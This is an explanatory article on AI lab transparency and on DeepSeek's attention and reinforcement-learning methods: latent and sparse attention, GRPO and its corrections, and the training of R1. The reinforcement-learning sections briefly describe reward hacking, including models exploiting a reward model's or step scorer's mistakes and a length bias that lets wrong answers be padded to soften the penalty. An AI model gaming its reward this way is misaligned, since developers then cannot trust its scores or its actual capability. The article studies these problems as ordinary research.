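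When labs stop publishing, other researchers also lose ideas they could build on. Google researchers published the Transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3 and GPT-4, in 2017. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now", a DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times. A former colleague said the company had come to care more about products than about sharing results for the public good, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. The chief executive of Iris.ai, a European start-up, warned in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) that DeepMind's rules would stifle innovation. Start-ups have an interest in reading larger companies' research for free, but a single paper can contribute a great deal to an industry, as the Transformer paper did.

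Outsiders also need information to check what companies claim. A high exam score means less if the questions were in the training data. OpenAI checked for this overlap in both GPT-3 and GPT-4, and Brown and colleagues admitted that a bug had left some test material in GPT-3's data. But researchers outside OpenAI cannot repeat those checks without the data, and Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed such overlap in 2025. British lawmakers also criticized Google for its delay in publishing a model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* argued that the way Google released the model broke its commitments to the US government.

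Companies could answer many of these complaints without helping their rivals much. A competitor learns little about training from a list of safety incidents or statistics on how people use a model. Similarly, DeepMind's reported reluctance to publicise weaknesses in Gemini mainly protects Google's reputation.

Deciding what to disclose is harder for training data, because the same list of sources that lets outsiders look for copyrighted books or leaked test questions also shows competitors what to collect. One compromise is to show the data only to independent auditors. IBM goes further, as the only company in the 2025 Index that gave outside parties access to its training data and the only one that described the data well enough for other researchers to replicate it.

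## What did DeepSeek invent in attention?

DeepSeek kept publishing its methods while OpenAI and Google disclosed less about theirs. Several of its most detailed papers deal with attention, the part of a language model that lets it use earlier text when it processes a new token. Since 2024 DeepSeek has repeatedly redesigned attention, mainly to reduce the computing resources that long prompts require. A model's answers reveal almost nothing about its attention layers, so these designs help show what a later developer took from published papers and what it worked out for itself.

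### Attention and the key-value cache

Inside the model, each token is a list of numbers, called a vector. An attention layer multiplies this vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the token's query with the keys of all tokens so far and takes a weighted average of their values:

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s, \quad a_{t,s} = \frac{e^{\,q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{\,q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

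Here *q_t* is the query of token *t*, *k_s* and *v_s* are the key and value of token *s*, and *d* is the length of a key. In "Anna lost her keys, so she", the query for "she" may closely match the key for "Anna". The layer's output for "she" then consists largely of information about Anna. Each layer does this in many heads in parallel, each with its own matrices.

A model writes one token at a time, and at every step it needs the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. Software stores them in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The size of the cache in bytes is

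$$\text{cache} = 2 \times n_{\text{layers}} \times n_{\text{sets}} \times d \times b \times L$$

The 2 stands for keys and values, *n*_sets is the number of separate sets of them in each layer, *b* is the number of bytes per number, and *L* is the number of tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers with 64 query heads each, and its keys are 128 numbers long, according to *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026). If every head had its own keys and values, each token would add 2 × 80 × 64 × 128, or about 1.3 million, numbers to the cache. At two bytes per number, a novel-length prompt of 128,000 tokens would take up 336 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model.

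A large cache takes up memory and also slows the model down. For every new token, the chip must fetch the stored keys and values but does little arithmetic with them, so memory speed limits how fast the model can generate text (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*).

### What Google had already published

Noam Shazeer of Google proposed multi-query attention in *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019). Each head keeps its own queries, but all heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. In the Llama example this would make the cache 64 times smaller.

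Sharing a single set can make the model worse, so *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp et al., 2023) proposed a compromise, grouped-query attention, in which small groups of heads share a set. The paper reported quality close to standard attention and speed close to multi-query attention. It also showed how to convert a finished model to multi-query attention with 5% of the model's original pretraining compute. Llama 3.1 70B uses grouped-query attention with eight sets per layer, which reduces the cache for the 128,000-token prompt from 336 to 42 gigabytes.

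### Multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention with its V2 model in May 2024 and used it again in V3. Google had reduced the number of sets of keys and values, while DeepSeek let every head have its own but stored them in compressed form.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out the equations. For each token *s*, the layer multiplies the token's vector *h_s* by a matrix to get a much shorter vector *c_s*, called the latent. Two more matrices for each head *i* can recover that head's key and value from it:

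$$c_s = W^{D} h_s, \quad k_{s,i} = W^{K}_i c_s, \quad v_{s,i} = W^{V}_i c_s$$

Training adjusts all these matrices together, so the model learns what to store in the latent. The cache holds the latent instead of the keys and values.

This seems to require a lot of extra work, because the software would have to rebuild the keys of up to 128,000 earlier tokens in every head each time it wrote a new one. A line of algebra avoids that:

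$$q \cdot (W^{K} c) = \big((W^{K})^{\top} q\big) \cdot c$$

The software can multiply the new token's query by the recovery matrix once and compare the result directly with the stored latents. For the values, it can average the latents first and then multiply by *W^V*. Developers can also merge the recovery matrices with the neighbouring ones in advance. All the heads then read the same stored vectors, as in multi-query attention, but each still applies its own matrices. The latents are longer than ordinary keys, so the comparisons take more arithmetic, but the chip usually has spare capacity for this while it waits for data from memory.

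The trick fails if the keys also encode position. Many models use rotary embedding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on a token's position in the text, so that the score for a query and a key reflects the distance between their tokens. With latent attention, this rotation would come between the query and the recovery matrix. Because the rotation is different for every earlier token, multiplying the query once would not be enough. The survey *DeepSeek* (2025) describes DeepSeek's solution, which is to leave the latent unrotated and store a second, short key for position that all the heads share. Each head's query gets a matching extra part, and the layer adds the position score to the content score.

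In V3, the latent has 512 numbers and the position key has 64, for a total of 576 per token in each layer. The table compares this with the other methods for a layer with 64 heads of 128 numbers each. DeepSeek's figure doesn't depend on the number of heads.

| Method | Numbers stored per token in each layer |
|---|---|
| Standard attention | 16,384 |
| Grouped-query attention, eight sets | 2,048 |
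| Multi-head latent attention, as in V3 | 576 |
| Multi-query attention | 256 |

For whole models, Zhao and colleagues give 70 kilobytes per token for V3, 328 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. The 128,000-token prompt would therefore need 9, 42 and 66 gigabytes. Some of the difference comes from V3 having fewer layers (61, compared with 80 in Qwen and 126 in Llama) rather than from latent attention. Per layer, latent attention takes a little over a quarter of the space that grouped-query attention does.

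The method's effect on quality is less certain. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes performance as comparable to standard attention, while *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) calls it better. The review summarises DeepSeek's own work, so it does not independently confirm either claim. DeepSeek later used the method in a model with 671 billion parameters, so its trials probably had not shown a serious loss of quality.

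A later developer also needs software that uses the algebra. *Positions Are Not Facts* found that a widely used library exposed 138,240 key and value numbers per token when running DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small version of V2, more than twice as many as for Llama 3.1 8B. The library was working with the recovered keys and values of every head, so it lost the savings the latent is meant to provide.

### Native Sparse Attention

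Latent attention makes each stored entry smaller, but the model still reads every one. Processing a prompt of *L* tokens takes about *L*²/2 comparisons per head in every layer, so doubling the prompt quadruples the work. *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that attention takes 70–80% of the time needed to generate a token after 64,000 tokens of text. Much of this computation is wasted because most earlier tokens get very little weight.

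Sparse attention skips some of the earlier tokens. *Layerwise Repacking* (2026) traces the approach back to the Sparse Transformer, a design from OpenAI. Later researchers limited attention to a window of recent tokens, deleted seemingly unimportant tokens from the cache, or selected promising blocks of text. Yuan and colleagues, most of them at DeepSeek, saw two common weaknesses in this work. Many methods were applied only after training, to models that had learned to rely on full attention. Others reduced the arithmetic without saving much time, because chips are slow at fetching data scattered across memory.

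Native Sparse Attention is part of the model from the start of training. It processes the earlier text in three ways and uses learned weights to combine the results:

- Compression turns each block of 32 tokens into one key and one value, with a new block starting every 16 tokens.
- Selection uses the scores from compression to find 16 promising blocks of 64 tokens, which the model reads in full.
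- A sliding window covers the latest 512 tokens.

After 65,536 tokens, the model reads 4,096 compressed entries, 1,024 selected tokens and 512 recent ones, or 5,632 in all, which is 11.6 times less than reading everything. Yuan and colleagues expect the model to generate text faster by the same factor, an estimate based on the amount of memory read. In timed tests on Nvidia A100 chips, attention ran up to nine times faster on the forward pass of training, in which the model makes its predictions, and up to six times faster on the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model.

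To check the effect on quality, the researchers trained two models with 27 billion parameters on 270 billion tokens, one with sparse attention and one with full attention. The sparse model averaged 0.456 on nine general benchmarks, compared with 0.443 for the full-attention model. On tests with long documents, it averaged 0.469, compared with 0.437. They then fine-tuned both models on mathematical solutions written by DeepSeek's R1 model. The sparse model solved 14.6% of problems from a hard school math competition, and the full-attention model solved 9.2%. Each design was trained only once, so the gains could partly be luck, but a seriously weaker design would be unlikely to score higher on all three kinds of test.

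The paper also reports methods that did not work. Grouping similar keys into clusters was slow and awkward to run on many chips. In a 3-billion-parameter model, training a separate scorer to select blocks gave a higher loss than Native Sparse Attention.

### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

Later in 2025 DeepSeek went back to a separate scorer. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which selects individual tokens instead of blocks. A small component called the lightning indexer scores every earlier token *s* for the current token *t*:

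$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j} \max\big(0,\; q^{I}_{t,j} \cdot k^{I}_{s}\big)$$

The layer computes the indexer's short queries *q^I* and weights *w* from the current token, and one short key *k^I* from each earlier token. The sum runs over a few indexer heads, and the calculation uses 8-bit numbers, which chips process quickly. The main attention, which still uses latents, then reads only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens.

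DeepSeek added this to an existing model, V3.1-Terminus. It first froze everything except the indexer, which it trained for 1,000 steps on 2.1 billion tokens to predict how the model's own heads distributed their attention. It then switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens, about 6% as many as V3's original pretraining used.

The work in the main attention now grows with *L* × *k* instead of *L*², where *k* is the number of tokens selected. For the last token of a 128,000-token prompt, the model reads 2,048 entries rather than 128,000, or 62 times fewer. Over the whole prompt, comparisons per head fall from 8.2 billion to 260 million, a factor of about 31. This saving is smaller because there are fewer entries to read for tokens near the beginning, even without selection.

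The indexer still scores all 8.2 billion pairs, however. *IndexCache* (2026) describes it as needing about an order of magnitude less computation than the main attention. If that means a tenth of the computation per pair, the indexer does the equivalent of about 820 million ordinary comparisons, three times as many as the attention that follows it. Total computation would then fall by a factor of about eight, rather than 31. The indexer's share of the computation also grows with prompt length, which is why *IndexCache* looks for ways to reuse one layer's selection in other layers. The cache does not shrink, because the model might select any token later and has to keep them all.

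DeepSeek compared the experimental version of V3.2, which uses sparse attention, with V3.1-Terminus and found no substantial loss on its benchmarks. The two models also had similar ratings on Chatbot Arena in November 2025, and the sparse model did better on two long-text tests that outsiders ran, by four points on one of them. The sparse model's extra training may have made up for a small loss from sparse attention, so this comparison isolates the effect of sparse attention less well than the one between the two 27-billion-parameter models.

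### V4's compressed attention

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash, two models that accept a million tokens. Their attention compresses the text itself by storing a single entry for several tokens. Two kinds of layers alternate through most of the network.

In a layer with Compressed Sparse Attention, the model keeps one compressed entry for every four tokens. Neighbouring entries overlap, so each draws on eight tokens. Learned weights determine how much each token contributes. An indexer scores the entries, and the main attention reads the 1,024 highest-scoring ones in V4-Pro or the top 512 in V4-Flash. In a layer with Heavily Compressed Attention, each entry covers 128 tokens, and the model reads every entry without an indexer.

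For a million-token prompt, a layer of the first kind scores 250,000 entries, and a layer of the second kind reads about 7,800. The model can read a compressed entry only once its block is complete, so both kinds of layer also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. This lets a token use others in its own block.

V4 no longer uses latent attention's recovery matrices or its separate position key. Each entry has 512 numbers and serves as both key and value for every head, which is a form of Google's multi-query attention. DeepSeek rotates the last 64 numbers of each entry and corrects the output with a reverse rotation.

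According to DeepSeek, the cache is about 2% of the size that grouped-query attention with eight sets would need, and the published settings support this. Each entry takes 576 bytes, because DeepSeek stores the 64 rotated numbers in two bytes each and the other 448 in one byte each. One kind of layer stores an entry for every four tokens, or 144 bytes per token, and the other stores one for every 128 tokens, or 4.5 bytes per token. The two average 74 bytes, which is 1.8% of the 4,096 bytes for grouped-query attention. This doesn't count the indexer's keys, which also need some space.

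DeepSeek estimates that, with a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per new token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needs. For V4-Flash, the figures are 10% and 7%. Differences in quality are harder to attribute to the new attention, because DeepSeek also changed the optimiser, the training data and the connections between layers.

The indexer in V4 has a quarter as many entries to score, but its work still grows with the square of the prompt's length. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) counts 21 layers with an indexer in V4-Flash and experiments with letting the model specify which parts of the text those indexers should scan. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes DeepSeek's revised version of the compressed attention and a hierarchical indexer.

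### How independent was this work?

The table separates what DeepSeek could read from what it added.

| Method | Published work it drew on | What DeepSeek added |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head latent attention, 2024 | multi-query and grouped-query attention, rotary embedding | one latent for all heads, with a separate position key |
| Native Sparse Attention, 2025 | sliding windows, selection of blocks, fast software for reading blocks | three branches trained together from the start |
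| DeepSeek Sparse Attention, 2025 | multi-query attention, scorers trained to imitate attention | a cheap indexer for single tokens, added to a finished model |
| V4's attention, 2026 | multi-query attention, attention sinks | compression across tokens at two rates, with an indexer for the compressed entries |

Google's papers contributed the most, starting with the Transformer. DeepSeek's papers repeatedly cite Shazeer's idea of sharing keys and values, which is the core of V4's design. V4 also uses attention sinks, which let a head give little weight to the whole text. The V4 paper credits them to OpenAI and to Xiao and colleagues. Some of the borrowed work came from China, where Jianlin Su and colleagues devised rotary embedding.

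Latent attention looks like the most original of the four. Compressing data into a small set of numbers is an old technique, but DeepSeek had to realize that the recovery step could be merged into other matrices, notice that rotary embedding prevented this, and find a workaround. DeepSeek Sparse Attention is closer to earlier work. Yuan and colleagues had tested a scorer trained in much the same way and noted its resemblance to a published method called SeerAttention. DeepSeek mostly made the idea take less computation and showed that it worked in a very large model.

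DeepSeek could not have gotten any of these designs through distillation. Developers have to decide how a model's layers work before they can train it on any text, and a frontier model's answers don't show how its own layers are built. The indexer learns from attention scores inside DeepSeek's model, and customers of a closed model never see that model's scores. DeepSeek's engineers may have asked a chatbot for ideas or for help with code, but that is different from training on its outputs. Distillation could have raised the finished models' benchmark scores, but it could not have made their caches smaller, and anyone can check the cache sizes from the released weights and code.

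DeepSeek did know from existing models that long prompts were practical and useful. Yuan and colleagues list Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro among the models that could already process entire codebases and long documents. They did not know how Google handled such long prompts.

### Did closed labs already have equivalents?

American companies may have had similar methods and kept them secret. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the handling of the key-value cache in DeepSeek's V3 as particularly innovative in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He also predicted that American and Chinese labs would soon use DeepSeek's efficiency improvements, "to the extent that US labs haven't already discovered them".

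That remark leaves open the possibility that someone else had an equivalent, but doesn't claim that anyone did. Amodei had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, since he runs a competitor and was arguing that its success did not weaken the case for restricting chip exports to China. His praise for the cache is therefore stronger evidence than his hint that others may have had something similar. The essay appeared before either of the sparse attention papers, so it doesn't cover them.

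It is still a serious possibility that frontier companies had secret equivalents of DeepSeek's methods. Amodei writes that every frontier company regularly finds ways to get more from its computing power, and a company with many customers saves a lot of money by shrinking its cache. But DeepSeek's work would be no less independent unless the secret methods had reached it through a leak or a new employee. Their existence would mean that DeepSeek had caught up in attention rather than taken the lead, and that secrecy had not stopped a capable follower from finding its own methods.

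Outsiders can look for indirect evidence by sending a closed model longer and longer prompts and timing each new token. The time per token should rise steadily with prompt length under full attention and more slowly under sparse attention. The results would be hard to interpret, because a company can change its chips or the number of users who share them. Outsiders can also inspect the open-weight models that some closed labs release, but these labs may save their best methods for the models they sell. Neither approach would reveal when a company first had a method. To show that a company had latent attention first, someone would need evidence dated before May 2024, such as a patent application, internal documents disclosed in a lawsuit, or consistent accounts from several former employees.

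## What did DeepSeek add to reinforcement learning?

DeepSeek's work on reinforcement learning made models better at mathematics and programming, whereas its attention designs mainly make a model cheaper to run. It published an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1. DeepSeek then used GRPO to train two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, which it released in January 2025.

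### How GRPO works

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang et al., 2024) introduced GRPO, a variant of PPO, the algorithm OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. PPO uses a network called the value function to predict an answer's score. GRPO removes this network and instead compares each answer's score with the scores of the model's other answers to the same question.

The model writes a group of *G* answers, and each receives a reward *r*. The advantage *A* of answer *i* is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

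$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question. Two are right and get a reward of 1, and six are wrong and get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

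GRPO adjusts the model to maximise this objective, averaged over many questions:

$$J = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i} \frac{1}{L_i} \sum_{t} \Big( \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t} \Big)$$

Here *L_i* is the number of tokens in answer *i*, and *t* runs over those tokens. The ratio ρ is a token's current probability under the model divided by its probability when the model generated the answer. The clip function is PPO's limit on the size of an update. If ε is 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a good answer stops improving the objective once that token has become 20% more likely. *D* estimates how far the model has drifted from a reference model, and β sets the penalty for that drift, as in InstructGPT.

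The value function is usually about as large as the model itself, so removing it saves a lot of memory. As a rule of thumb, a network in training takes about 16 bytes per parameter and a fixed one takes 2. For a model with 7 billion parameters, PPO would need about 252 gigabytes: 112 each for the model and the value function, and 14 each for the reward model and the reference model. GRPO would need about 140. Both totals leave out the working memory for the text being processed. However, GRPO requires a developer to generate many answers to each question, and Shao and colleagues used 64.

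A value function is harder to train on long chains of thought, because it has to predict the final score from a partial answer that the model may later revise. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when one setting was left at its default value, but nearly as well after DeepSeek tuned that setting. GRPO therefore seems to help more by saving memory and tuning than by improving the finished model.

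### What GRPO added to DeepSeekMath

Shao and colleagues first applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from worked solutions. The model's score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on a Chinese test, even though the reinforcement learning used only questions related to GSM8K and MATH, which are in English.

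Earlier training contributed more to the result than reinforcement learning did. DeepSeek had trained the base model on text that included 120 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, and that model scored 36.2% on MATH. Training on the worked solutions then raised the score by about ten points, and reinforcement learning added another five.

The researchers also had the model answer each question several times. Reinforcement learning made the most common answer more likely to be right, but did not make it more likely that at least one answer was right. The researchers concluded that the model had become more reliable at producing solutions it could already find, rather than fundamentally more capable.

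In DeepSeekMath, the rewards still came from a trained reward model, and scoring every step of a solution worked better than scoring only the end. DeepSeek dropped both the reward model and the step scores when it trained R1-Zero.

### R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the base version of V3 without any worked examples. A short prompt told the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Simple rules determined the reward and gave equal weight to whether the answer was correct and whether the model had used the tags. Software checked the answer by comparing it with a known solution or by running the model's code on test cases.

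No part of the reward depended on the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that human examples would limit the strategies the model tried. They avoided trained reward models because a model can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes (reward hacking).

At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Over the run, its score on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about 5 correct answers to about 23. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

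The 77.9% figure comes from the version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. The January preprint gave 71.0%. Both versions report 86.7% when the model answers each problem repeatedly and only its most common answer counts. The *Nature* version also includes many training settings that the preprint left out. Developers who started work in early 2025 therefore had a good description of the method but had to find workable settings themselves.

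R1-Zero's answers became longer throughout training, eventually reaching thousands of tokens. The model went back over its work more often, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. Part of the growth in length came from the researchers' decision to double the maximum length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, when both length and accuracy jumped. *DeepSeek-R1*, however, attributes the growth solely to the model's own adaptation.

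### The four stages of R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was also poor at tasks such as writing, which its training had not covered. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages, again starting from the base version of V3:

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on thousands of readable chains of thought. Most of the material came from R1-Zero's correct answers, which people and DeepSeek's V3 model had rewritten in a more natural style.
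2. The model went through reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, including a new one for keeping to a single language.
3. DeepSeek used the resulting model to write many solutions and kept the correct ones. It combined about 600,000 of these with 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning combined the rules with trained reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

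*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, argues that the trained reward models were feasible in the fourth stage only because the language model's reasoning was already solid. Even then, DeepSeek used them for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps. In one experiment with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the language model got worse at competitive programming.

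The table shows how the scores changed. Codeforces is a programming competition, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model to judge how often a model's answers beat a fixed opponent's.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1444 | 24.7% |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0% | 1534 | 50.1% |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0% | 1687 | 55.8% |
| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1% | 1746 | 62.1% |
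| R1 after stage 4 | 79.8% | 2029 | 87.6% |

The extra stages improved general usefulness and programming much more than mathematics. R1-Zero scored higher than R1 on a Chinese mathematics olympiad and a set of graduate-level science questions. In the preprint, R1 led R1-Zero on AIME by almost nine points, compared with two in the later version, so the worked examples would have seemed more important to its readers.

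### What did not work

The preprint also describes two approaches that DeepSeek abandoned. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history from the preprint, notes that DeepSeek tried both early in R1's development.

DeepSeek tried a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning. It found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, and harder to tell whether a given step was right. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labels would have been too slow to collect at scale. The model being trained could also learn to exploit the scorer. Shao and colleagues had found step scores helpful a year earlier, but their model's answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, so the approach may suit short solutions better.

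DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which explores several possible continuations at each point. A text can continue in far more ways than a board game, so DeepSeek limited the number of branches, but the model then tended to settle for mediocre solutions. The search also depended on a value model to judge partial answers, and DeepSeek struggled to train a good one.

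Reports of failure like these are rare and can save later developers months of work. They may also mislead, since a team with better labels or a different search method might succeed.

### Reproductions

Other researchers soon got R1-Zero's method to work on small models. One project, TinyZero, was online by 24 January 2025, within days of R1's release. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists several more projects in which answers grew longer during training, as they had in DeepSeek's.

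Liu and colleagues also published their own training recipe. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on competition problems, using eight Nvidia A100 chips for 27 hours. The model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, which was the best result for its size at the time but far below the score of R1-Zero, which has almost a hundred times as many parameters.

Most of these projects used Qwen2.5 models, which makes their results look more impressive than they are. Liu and colleagues found that these models answer questions well without any special prompt, perhaps because Alibaba had included question-and-answer pairs in pretraining. DeepSeek's prompt made them perform worse. It lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on five mathematics tests from 33.1% to 7.9%. Reinforcement learning on suitable questions raised the average to about 40% with or without the prompt.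 A team that used DeepSeek's prompt would therefore have measured a gain of about 32 points, but about 25 of those would only have reversed the drop caused by the prompt.

Reinforcement learning also did little for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model until the researchers gave it extra pretraining on mathematics. A developer who copies the method still needs a base model that gets some answers right, because the model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong.

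### Corrections to the formula

Liu and colleagues found two biases in GRPO. The first comes from dividing each answer's advantage by the answer's length. In the earlier example, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. The penalty per token is 0.0058 if that answer is 100 tokens long, but only 0.00058 if it is 1,000 tokens long. The model can therefore reduce the penalty per token by making wrong answers longer.

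The second comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which is small when almost all the answers are right or almost all are wrong. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. If only one of the eight answers were right, its advantage would be 2.65 rather than 1.73.

Their version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), leaves out both divisions. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, answers kept getting longer under GRPO even after rewards began to level off. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter, with similar accuracy.

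This suggests that longer answers are not always a sign of better reasoning. The length bias may not have affected R1-Zero, because the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length, though the training software may not have followed the formula exactly. Liu and colleagues found division by length in all five open-source PPO programs they checked, some of which were older than GRPO, so DeepSeek was evidently not the only source of the problem.

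Whether the second bias is a mistake depends on what the developer wants. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives what each method maximises when the groups are very large. If *p* is the model's success rate on a question, Dr. GRPO maximises the average of *p*, and GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √*p*. The strength of the training signal is *p*(1 − *p*) for Dr. GRPO and the square root of that for GRPO. Under Dr. GRPO, a question the model solves 10% of the time gets a signal 36% as strong as one it solves half the time. Under GRPO, the figure is 60%. Both methods learn most from questions of medium difficulty, but GRPO learns relatively more from rare successes, which a developer might prefer.

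ByteDance and Tsinghua University published another revision, DAPO, in March 2025. The team complained that DeepSeek's preprint had left out key details of the training. It made four main changes:

- It raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, so that unlikely tokens could become more common.
- It replaced questions whose answers were all right or all wrong.
- It averaged over all the tokens in a batch, which removes most of the length bias.
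- It penalised answers that came close to the maximum length.

A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, trained with DAPO, scored 50% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reported 47% after applying the R1-Zero method to the same base model, using twice as many training steps.

DeepSeek had also loosened the clipping, by much more than DAPO did. It set ε to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning and found that lower values made the model worse, but it disclosed this only in the later version of its paper. The DAPO team therefore had to discover for itself that the usual limit was too tight.

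In July 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team introduced GSPO, a method that calculates the ratio ρ once for the whole answer, adjusted for length, instead of separately for each token. Ratios for single tokens are noisy, and the team found that these ratios could make long training runs collapse. Mixture-of-experts models were especially vulnerable, because an update to the model can change which experts process a token.

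### Where the self-checking came from

DeepSeek's researchers were especially struck when a partly trained R1-Zero stopped in the middle of a problem and began to re-examine its work. They called this an "aha moment" and presented re-examining as a strategy the model had developed by itself.

Liu and colleagues tested whether R1-Zero's self-reflection was new by giving 500 MATH questions to the base version of V3, from which DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero. The base model already wrote phrases such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking", and sometimes suggested checking its work. R1-Zero did so more often, but its answers were not necessarily more accurate when they contained such remarks.

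Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have strengthened a behavior that V3 had already learned in pretraining. Consistent with this, DeepSeek later acknowledged that V3's pretraining data contained a lot of written-out reasoning, which helped the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of that text came from OpenAI's models, so V3 may have been unintentionally distilled from them.

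The improvement on AIME is still real. A model that solves 23 problems instead of 5 is much more useful, even if it had some chance of solving the other 18 before reinforcement learning. But a developer with a weaker base model should expect a smaller gain from the same training method.

### What developers use in 2026

GRPO and its variants are now standard. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) calls GRPO the most popular reinforcement-learning algorithm for reasoning tasks, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, presents Dr. GRPO and DAPO as fixes for it. Researchers often adopt only some of these fixes. For example, *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. In a test on an 8-billion-parameter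 Llama model, this raised the paper's measure of how honestly the model expresses uncertainty by 0.06.

DeepSeek kept GRPO for V3.2, described in December 2025, but made training more stable. It updates the model several times on each large batch of answers, so the later updates use answers from an outdated version of the model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a rule for ignoring below-average answers that the current model would be much less or more likely to write than the version that generated them. DeepSeek also corrected its estimate of the drift penalty to account for the outdated answers.

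Some developers have replaced the loss function as well, as Meta's researchers did when they adopted MiniMax's.

### What was DeepSeek's own?

GRPO modifies PPO, and OpenAI's papers on human feedback had already shown how to use PPO on language models. GRPO also compares several answers to the same question, an idea Wouter Kool and colleagues had proposed in 2019. Their method, known as RLOO, compares each answer with the average of the others. Another team applied it to language models in February 2024, the same month DeepSeek published GRPO.

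*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field with later updates, shows that the advantages in Dr. GRPO and RLOO differ only by a constant factor (8/7 with eight answers). Dividing by each group's standard deviation was therefore one of GRPO's more distinctive parts, but many researchers now leave it out. DeepSeek's more lasting contribution to the algorithm was to combine group comparisons with PPO's clipping and show that the result worked on very large models.

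Before R1, researchers had also published methods that used checkable answers to reward models. In 2023, they were having models write many solutions and fine-tuning the models on the correct ones. That method ignores wrong answers, while GRPO also makes them less likely. Shao and colleagues found that GRPO did better. In November 2024, two months before R1, Lambert and colleagues described reinforcement learning with checkable rewards as the last stage of training Tülu 3.

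Reinforcement learning had not raised the average score of Tülu 3's 70-billion-parameter model. That average covered a wider range of tasks than AIME, but even allowing for that, a reader of the Tülu 3 paper could not have predicted R1-Zero's gain on AIME. DeepSeek's main discovery was how far a strong base model could improve with simple rewards, very long answers and thousands of training steps.

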